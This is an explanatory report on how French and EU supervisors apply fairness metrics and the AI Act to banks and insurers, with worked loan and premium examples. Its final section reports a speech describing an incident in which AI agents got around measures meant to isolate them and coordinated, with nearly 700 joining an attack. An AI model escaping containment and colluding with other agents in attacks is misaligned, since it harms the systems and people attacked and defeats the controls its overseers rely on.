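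The law allows some such differences. EIOPA repeats guidance from the European Commission that insurers should remove stand-in variables, or *proxies*, unless they serve a legitimate aim and are appropriate and necessary. An insurer may charge more for a powerful engine, even though men drive more powerful cars on average, because engine size is directly related to risk, but it must not charge tall drivers more, because height matters only as a sign of gender.

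### Three definitions of fairness

On the day of the meeting, the ACPR also published *Algorithmic fairness in the financial sector*, a discussion paper by members of its staff (Chhun, Fliche and Uri, 2026). In the paper's terms, a *disparity* is any systematic difference between groups, and a *bias* is a disparity that departs from some stated standard. *Discrimination* is a bias that is unacceptable in its context, above all because the law forbids it. The gap between €179 and €164 is a disparity. Whether it is also a bias or discrimination depends on which variables produce it and why the insurer uses them.

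The paper then compares three families of fairness metrics. In the usual notation, *A* is the group a person belongs to, *Y* is the actual outcome, *Ŷ* is the model's prediction or decision, and ⊥ means "is statistically independent of".

- **Independence** (*Ŷ* ⊥ *A*) means that the model's decisions do not depend on the group. A bank approves the same share of men and women.
- **Separation** (*Ŷ* ⊥ *A* | *Y*) means that they do not depend on the group among people who turn out the same way. Men who would repay a loan have the same chance of approval as women who would repay, and the same is true of men and women who would not.
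- **Sufficiency** (*Y* ⊥ *A* | *Ŷ*) means that a decision is equally reliable for each group. Approved men repay as often as approved women, and refused men would have defaulted as often as refused women.

EIOPA's annex contains the same ideas under the names demographic parity, equalised odds and calibration.

Chhun and colleagues illustrate them with 200 loan applicants. In group A, 80 of the 100 applicants would repay, and in group B, 50 of the 100 would. The bank adjusts its model to satisfy one definition at a time. Each cell gives the result for group A, then for group B.

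| | Independence | Separation | Sufficiency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applicants approved | 60% / 60% | 74% / 50% | 80% / 40% |
| Approved, among those who would repay | 75% / 100% | 90% / 90% | 95% / 76% |
| Approved, among those who would default | 0% / 20% | 10% / 10% | 20% / 4% |
| Approved applicants who repay | 100% / 83% | 97% / 90% | 95% / 95% |
| Refused applicants who would have defaulted | 50% / 100% | 69% / 90% | 80% / 80% |

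(The paper prints 80 per cent instead of 100 per cent for group B in the second row, but in its own scenario the bank approves all 50 of the applicants who would repay.)

Under independence, the bank turns away 20 good borrowers from group A and lends to 10 people in group B who will default. Under sufficiency, its decisions are equally reliable for both groups, but it turns away 12 of the 50 good borrowers in group B and only 4 of the 80 in group A.

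### Why they conflict

The definitions conflict because the two groups repay at different rates. Let *p* be the share of a group that would repay, *t* the share of good borrowers the bank approves, and *f* the share of bad borrowers it approves. The group's approval rate is then *tp* + *f*(1 − *p*).

Separation makes *t* and *f* the same for both groups, so their approval rates differ by (*t* − *f*) × (*p*<sub>A</sub> − *p*<sub>B</sub>). In the example, the gap is 0.8 × 0.3, or 24 percentage points (74 against 50 per cent). Independence requires a gap of zero. If the groups repay at different rates, the gap is zero only when *t* equals *f*, in which case the model does not distinguish good borrowers from bad.

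Separation also conflicts with sufficiency. The share of approved borrowers who repay is *tp* divided by the approval rate. If *t* and *f* are the same for both groups, this share is higher in the group with the higher *p*, unless the bank approves no bad borrowers. The same reasoning applies to refusals, so in practice both definitions can hold only if the model makes no mistakes.

Independence and sufficiency cannot both hold, because the two groups have different overall repayment rates. If the bank approved the same share of each group, and approved applicants repaid at the same rate in both groups, and the same was true of refused applicants, the overall rates would be equal.

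Chhun and colleagues slightly overstate the result when they write that no model can satisfy even two of the definitions if the groups differ. Their own paper contains two exceptions, though neither is much help to a real bank or insurer. A bank that approves half of each group at random satisfies independence and separation, and a bank that approves exactly the 130 people who would repay satisfies separation and sufficiency.

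### Which definition suits a car insurer?

The same ideas apply to a premium, although it is an amount rather than a yes-or-no decision. If every driver pays €171.40, independence holds because men and women pay the same, but sufficiency fails because men and women who pay that premium cost the insurer different amounts. If the proxies restore the gap between men's and women's premiums, sufficiency roughly holds and independence fails.

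Sufficiency is closest to the usual actuarial idea of fairness, that customers with the same risk pay the same price. EIOPA warns that some of the group metrics in its annex could contradict this idea. It advises insurers to treat these metrics with caution and to choose what suits their business, but does not explain how to choose.

Chhun and colleagues suggest that an insurer first check whether any rule requires equal outcomes. They conclude that French and EU law currently do not require this in finance, since *Test-Achats* restricts the inputs to a pricing model, not the average premiums it produces. The insurer should then ask how much the groups differ in risk, and why. Sufficiency makes sense if the differences reflect risks that the insurer may legitimately price, while separation may be better if they mostly reflect past disadvantage. The insurer should also consider which kind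 of mistake does more harm. For the car insurer, this suggests using sufficiency and checking each variable that might stand in for gender.

They also go further than EIOPA on measurement. They recommend reporting a confidence interval with every metric and, where no significant gap appears, the smallest gap that the test could have detected. In the motor example, with 1,000 men and 1,000 women, the 95 per cent confidence interval for the gap of 0.74 percentage points would run from about −1.7 to 3.2, so the insurer could not tell the gap from chance. With 50,000 of each, it would run from about 0.4 to 1.1. Testing many groups increases the risk of false positives. An insurer that tests 20 groups has a 64 per cent chance of finding at least one "significant" gap even if its model is perfectly fair.

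Comparing men with women may also hide a problem that affects only women under 25, so the paper encourages firms to look at combinations of characteristics. The banks and insurers that attended the ACPR's workshops on fairness in 2025 almost always examined one characteristic at a time. Most collected only gender, age and place of residence, plus health data for some policies. An insurer that does not know its customers' ethnic origin cannot directly measure whether its postcode variable disadvantages an ethnic group.

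The paper does not set a threshold for an unacceptable gap. It rejects the American four-fifths rule as a general test because the rule has no robust scientific basis. Under that rule, a group's selection rate should be at least 80 per cent of the highest group's. The premiums in the example would easily pass a similar test, since €164 is 92 per cent of €179, even if the insurer had produced the gap with an unlawful variable such as height.

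### How the paper relates to EIOPA's Opinion

Chhun and colleagues summarise the advice in EIOPA's Opinion on bias, monitoring and staff training, and refer readers to its list of metrics. They add guidance on choosing and measuring these metrics, which EIOPA left out, and extend the discussion to banks and high-risk systems. They depart from EIOPA's list mainly on *individual fairness*, the idea that similar people should receive similar treatment. EIOPA includes it and gives the example of equal premiums for equal risk profiles. Chhun and colleagues see its appeal but set it aside because it requires an objective measure of similarity and data free of past discrimination.

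The paper came out eleven months after the Opinion, so it cannot have influenced the Opinion. It shows ACPR staff developing a European text at national level, and might eventually inform the more detailed guidance that EIOPA has said it may produce. The paper is not an official ACPR position. Fliche, who co-wrote it, also co-wrote the ACPR's two earlier papers on AI.

The ACPR's *Discussion paper “Algorithmic Fairness in the Financial Sector” Consultation questionnaire* (2026) has 24 questions, including how firms detect proxies, how they should set thresholds, and whether they need to collect more sensitive data to find discrimination. The consultation closed on 30 September 2026, and the ACPR planned to publish a summary of the replies by the end of the year.

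## How are supervisors fitting the AI Act to finance, and what has the ACPR contributed?

Supervisors are mainly treating the AI Act as an addition to the rules that banks and insurers already follow. The EBA and EIOPA have compared the Act with financial law and found that the two impose much the same requirements. It remains unclear whether the Act covers the simple statistical formulas that many lenders use to score loan applicants. The ACPR takes part in European groups on these matters, but its most visible contribution is a method, still in development, for auditing AI systems.

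### Who works out the details

The AI Act leaves many details to later guidance, and the European Commission's AI Office oversees most of that guidance. The office also monitors general-purpose AI models, the large models behind products such as chatbots. The AI Board, which has one representative for each member state, advises the Commission and coordinates the national authorities. The Board's subgroup on financial services discusses how the Act overlaps with financial law and which financial uses count as high-risk.

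The EBA, EIOPA and ESMA (the EU's securities markets agency) help the national authorities that will enforce the Act, and compare the Act with the rules of their own sectors. Two European standards bodies, CEN and CENELEC, are writing technical standards to show providers of high-risk systems how to comply. The Commission then decides whether to adopt these standards.

When the ACPR met the industry on 1 July 2026, the standards were not ready and the Commission had not yet published guidelines on the requirements for high-risk systems. The CNIL, the French data protection authority, said at the meeting that it was leading the work on guidelines about the Act and data protection law. The ACPR did not describe a similar role for itself in writing a European text.

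### What the comparison with banking law found

In November 2025 the EBA compared the AI Act with the existing rules for banks and payment firms and wrote to the Commission about it, as the law firm Linklaters reports in *EU authorities weigh up impact of AI regulation on financial services*. Such a comparison, called a mapping, looks for an equivalent in financial law to each requirement in the Act. For example, the Act requires the provider of a high-risk system to run a quality management system. A bank that builds its own scoring model already has internal controls under banking law, and Beau points out that the Act accepts these instead, with a few exceptions.

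According to the ACPR's July 2026 summary, the main finding of the European mapping work is that the requirements are very close, although their stated aims and presentation differ. The ACPR concludes that it should design one framework for supervising AI, whichever law applies to a given system.

Similar requirements may still lead to different supervision. In its *Opinion of the European Central Bank of 13 March 2026*, the ECB warned that banking supervisors have different priorities from the authorities enforcing the AI Act, and generally will not or cannot pursue breaches of it. A bank's controls could therefore satisfy its banking supervisor even if no one has checked whether its scoring model discriminates.

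### Which systems are high-risk?

The Commission's draft guidelines of 2026 set out more precisely which financial systems fall into the high-risk categories. The ACPR presented the main points, which come to the following:

| System | High-risk under the draft? |
|---|---|
| Assesses whether an individual can repay a loan | Yes |
| Only sets the interest rate | No |
| Mainly detects fraud in lending | No |
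| Assesses risk or sets prices in life or health insurance, even if it mainly detects fraud | Yes |
| Does the same for loan insurance, personal pensions or long-term care insurance | Yes |
| Does the same for investment products sold as insurance | No |

Whether a system is high-risk depends only on its intended purpose. A scoring model is high-risk even if a loan officer makes the final decision, and a lender cannot avoid this classification by splitting the model into smaller systems that together influence the decision. The exception for interest rates may be harder to apply, because a very high rate can deter an applicant almost as effectively as a refusal.

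### Does a simple regression count as AI?

Many lenders score applicants with logistic regression. Suppose a bank uses this invented formula, in which *L* is the number of late payments in the past year and *D* is the share of income that goes to debts:

*z* = −4 + 0.8*L* + 2*D*

The estimated probability of default is 1/(1 + e<sup>−*z*</sup>). An applicant with two late payments who spends 40 per cent of her income on debts has a *z* of −1.6 and a probability of 16.8 per cent. Without the late payments, her probability would be 3.9 per cent. Anyone with the formula can calculate exactly how much the late payments raised her probability. But the bank estimated the three numbers in the formula from past loans, much as it would train a machine-learning model.

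The Act applies to this formula only if it is an AI system. In that case it would also be high-risk, because it assesses an individual's creditworthiness, and the bank would have to meet all the Act's requirements for high-risk systems.

The Act defines an AI system as a machine-based system that, among other things, "infers, from the input it receives, how to generate outputs" such as predictions. The European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on the definition of an artificial intelligence system* (2025) divide the definition into seven elements. The formula easily meets most of them because it runs on a computer, produces predictions and can influence a lending decision. It does not adapt after the bank starts using it, but the definition does not require that. The dispute is therefore about whether it "infers" how to generate its outputs.

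The guidelines are unclear about whether regression counts as AI. They count learning from labelled examples as inference, and mention fraud detection systems trained on labelled transactions. A regression trained on past loans labelled "repaid" or "defaulted" learns in the same way. However, paragraph 42 excludes systems that improve mathematical optimisation, or that speed up or approximate "traditional, well established optimisation methods, such as linear or logistic regression methods". This could exclude regression itself, or only software that helps to carry it out.

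Readers disagreed as soon as the Commission published the first version in February 2025. Bertuzzi (2025) reported in *AI developers, users see guidelines on EU's definition of AI system* that the Commission had excluded systems based on logistic regression. But the Irish Council for Civil Liberties argued in *AI system definition guidelines fail to provide clarity* that the exclusion applies only to optimisation and that the Act covers regression used for other purposes.

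The rest of the guidelines does not settle the matter. The European Commission treats long-standing use as a sign that a system does only "basic data processing", which would favour excluding regression. But it also says such processing involves no learning or modelling at any stage, and the bank's formula involves both. Another exclusion covers very simple predictors, such as using last week's average temperature to forecast tomorrow's, but a useful credit score does more than that. The Council for Civil Liberties has the stronger argument on the wording, but the guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can give a final answer.

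Lenders wanted the uncertainty removed, and the Luxembourg bankers' association, ABBL, asked for the Act to exclude linear and logistic regression from its definition of AI. The German financial and insurance industry argued in *Key Considerations for the Implementation of the AI Act* that a regression model used on its own is not an AI system, and noted that some national supervisors were having trouble interpreting the definition.

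In March 2026, the ECB made a narrower request, to exclude linear and logistic regression for credit scoring from the high-risk category. This could leave them within the definition of AI but free of the strictest duties. The ECB argued mainly that these models have a small, stable set of parameters whose effects anyone can examine with standard statistical tools. They are also already subject to banking rules, so the extra duties would add costs without reducing risk much. The exclusion would not apply to a regression that forms part of a more complex AI system.

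The ECB's argument works well for explainability but less well for discrimination. A lender could understand every number in its formula and still need to check for variables that stand in for gender, as in the ACPR's motor insurance example.

According to the ACPR, the EBA and EIOPA also sought a change. The three bodies first tried to have the Act itself amended through the Digital Omnibus on AI, a law to simplify it, but failed. The ECB's opinion came late for this purpose. It is dated 13 March 2026, the day the Council of the EU, which represents the member states, adopted its negotiating position, according to the European Parliament's research service in *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). The three bodies then sought a change to the list of high-risk uses, which the Commission can update, through the consultation on the Commission's draft guidelines. This second attempt had produced no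 result by the ACPR's July meeting.

At that meeting the ACPR called paragraph 42 ambiguous and said that everyone concerned faced uncertainty, but it did not say whether regression should be covered. The ECB's Governing Council, which includes the governor of the Banque de France, adopted the ECB's opinion, but the adoption does not show what the governor argued.

### What the Digital Omnibus changed

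The Omnibus mainly gave firms more time. The high-risk duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but the standards were late, so the Commission proposed to postpone them until the standards were ready. Legislators preferred a fixed date, and Leaseurope's *New application dates for high-risk AI system rules* (2026) gives it as 2 December 2027 for systems such as credit scoring. Firms may therefore still have to comply before the standards are finished.

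According to the law firm Cuatrecasas in *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026), the final law appeared on 24 July 2026 and took effect three days later, less than a week before the old deadline. However, the duty to tell people that they are dealing with an AI system, which matters for banks' customer chatbots, kept its original date of 2 August 2026.

The Omnibus, formally *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), also makes it easier to test for discrimination. The original Act allowed providers of high-risk systems to use sensitive personal data to find and correct bias. The Omnibus extends this permission to firms that use high-risk systems, and to providers and users of other AI systems, where strictly necessary. A car insurer could in principle use data on ethnic origin to check whether its postcode variable disadvantages an ethnic group. The permission does not require such a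 test, and the insurer would still have to obtain the data lawfully.

Another change makes the AI Office solely responsible, with some exceptions, for supervising AI systems built on general-purpose models when the same company provides both. A draft from February 2026 made exceptions for certain regulated products and critical infrastructure, but not for finance. The Council of the EU's *MS comments on the second Presidency compromise text* (2026) collect the replies of 21 countries, including France. Germany asked for an exception for credit scoring and for life and health insurance, so that financial supervisors would keep their role. Ireland asked whether the AI Office would take over supervision of credit-scoring systems of this kind.

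The final compromise did include an exception for finance, although this does not prove that Germany's request caused the change.

The scope of the exception is less clear, because the French authorities describe it differently. The ACPR described it as covering AI systems *used* by financial institutions, while the CNIL's slides for the same meeting describe systems *provided* by them. If a bank bought a loan-assessment assistant from the company that built the underlying model, the ACPR would supervise it under the first description and the AI Office under the second.

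### The ACPR's expected role

Under the AI Act, national financial supervisors generally oversee high-risk AI systems in finance, but each country has to designate its authorities. The French government proposed the ACPR in the DDADUE bill, which adapts French law to several EU texts. Parliament was still examining the bill on 1 July 2026, and the ACPR told the industry that its plans assumed it would pass. In a September speech, *Intelligence artificielle : les nouvelles frontières du risque* (2026), Beau said without qualification that the ACPR would oversee these systems from December 2027.

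The new role would place the ACPR in two systems of supervision. For a large French bank, the ECB decides on the capital model, with help from ACPR staff, while the ACPR would check the model that scores individual applicants under the AI Act. The two models are often closely linked, and the ECB fears that the authorities could examine them at different times and give conflicting advice.

Sharing information would help, but the law mainly provides for it in one direction. The national authority enforcing the Act must pass relevant findings to the ECB. The ECB asked for an explicit legal basis to share its own findings with that authority, for example on how a bank manages the risks of its AI. It acknowledged that this would not fully solve the problem, because the same model would still have to satisfy two sets of rules.

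### What supervisors know about banks' AI

The EBA's *Rising application of AI in EU banking and payments sector* (2025) reported that 92 per cent of EU banks were using AI and the other 8 per cent were testing or discussing it. The ACPR surveyed 9 banks and 35 insurers in 2025, and Beau reported that almost all banks and insurers used at least one AI application. The survey covered only a small part of the more than 1,200 firms the ACPR oversees, so its results may not hold for all of them.

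These figures measure how widely firms use AI, not how well they manage it. Linklaters reports that the ECB found only a few banks had adapted their data management standards to AI models. The ECB plans to follow up in its existing work on how banks collect and report risk data. It is also looking for weaknesses in cybersecurity and in how banks manage outside suppliers. To prepare for the AI Act, banks were drawing up inventories of their AI systems and assessing their own compliance.

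The ACPR says that financial law already allows it to supervise any AI system that could endanger a firm or its customers, but that it does not yet use this power in practice. It also observes that firms use AI mostly outside the two high-risk uses, so it would miss most of the sector's AI if it examined only those.

### How the ACPR plans to audit AI

The ACPR plans to collect information about firms' systems, rate their risks and decide which to examine first. Its audit method has four priority areas: performance and robustness, explainability, fairness, and cybersecurity and privacy. The list resembles the four criteria that Dupont and colleagues proposed in 2020, but it adds cybersecurity and privacy and gives fairness its own heading. The 2020 criteria treated fairness partly as a matter of data management.

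Fairness is the most developed of the newer areas, thanks to the paper by Chhun and colleagues. Work on explainability is less advanced. The ACPR distinguishes producing an explanation from making it useful to the person who receives it, and thinks firms pay too little attention to the second. Even an accurate explanation can mislead. For example, the woman who was refused a kitchen loan might learn that her debts lowered her score and wrongly conclude that repaying one of them would get her the loan.

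The ACPR planned to hold workshops on explainability from summer 2026, using AI systems that firms already use, and to publish a discussion paper in late 2026 or early 2027. It also takes part in working groups on explainability at the SSM, the EBA and EIOPA. It presents these groups as one of the sources for its paper but does not say what it has contributed to them.

According to Beau, the ACPR's inspectors already use a tool called LUCIA to analyse large volumes of bank transactions and assess how well a bank's models detect money laundering. This is a step towards the independent tests that the 2020 paper proposed. For harder technical questions, the ACPR expects to rely on outside help, including from research institutes and a pool of experts shared among French authorities.

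### The most advanced models

Beau's September speech also discussed how the most capable AI models can find weaknesses in computer code and help attackers exploit them, a risk that the ACPR's audits could not address on their own. Beau cited an incident that summer involving Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI's agents got around the measures meant to isolate them and coordinated with one another, until nearly 700 were taking part in an attack.

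Beau considered DORA and the AI Act a solid start but probably not enough for such models. He said that the ACPR was calling internationally for three further safeguards:

- **Staged release.** Developers would make the most powerful models available gradually and under control.
- **Early access for trusted partners.** Only selected partners, for example within the G7, would be able to use a new model at first.
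- **Independent evaluation.** Europe in particular would develop its own capacity to test models.

According to Beau, the European Commission supports this approach in its recent action plan on AI and cybersecurity. He said this right after mentioning independent evaluation, so it most clearly applies to that proposal. It is weaker evidence that the Commission also supports staged release or early access. Beau did not claim that the ACPR had inspired the plan.

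Under DORA, the ACPR can require banks and insurers to protect themselves, but it cannot decide when an AI company releases a model, so it depends on others to adopt these proposals. Someone would also have to decide who counts as a trusted partner for early access. Of the EU countries, only France, Germany and Italy are G7 members in their own right, and banks in the others would need the same chance to find and fix their weaknesses before attackers could use the model.
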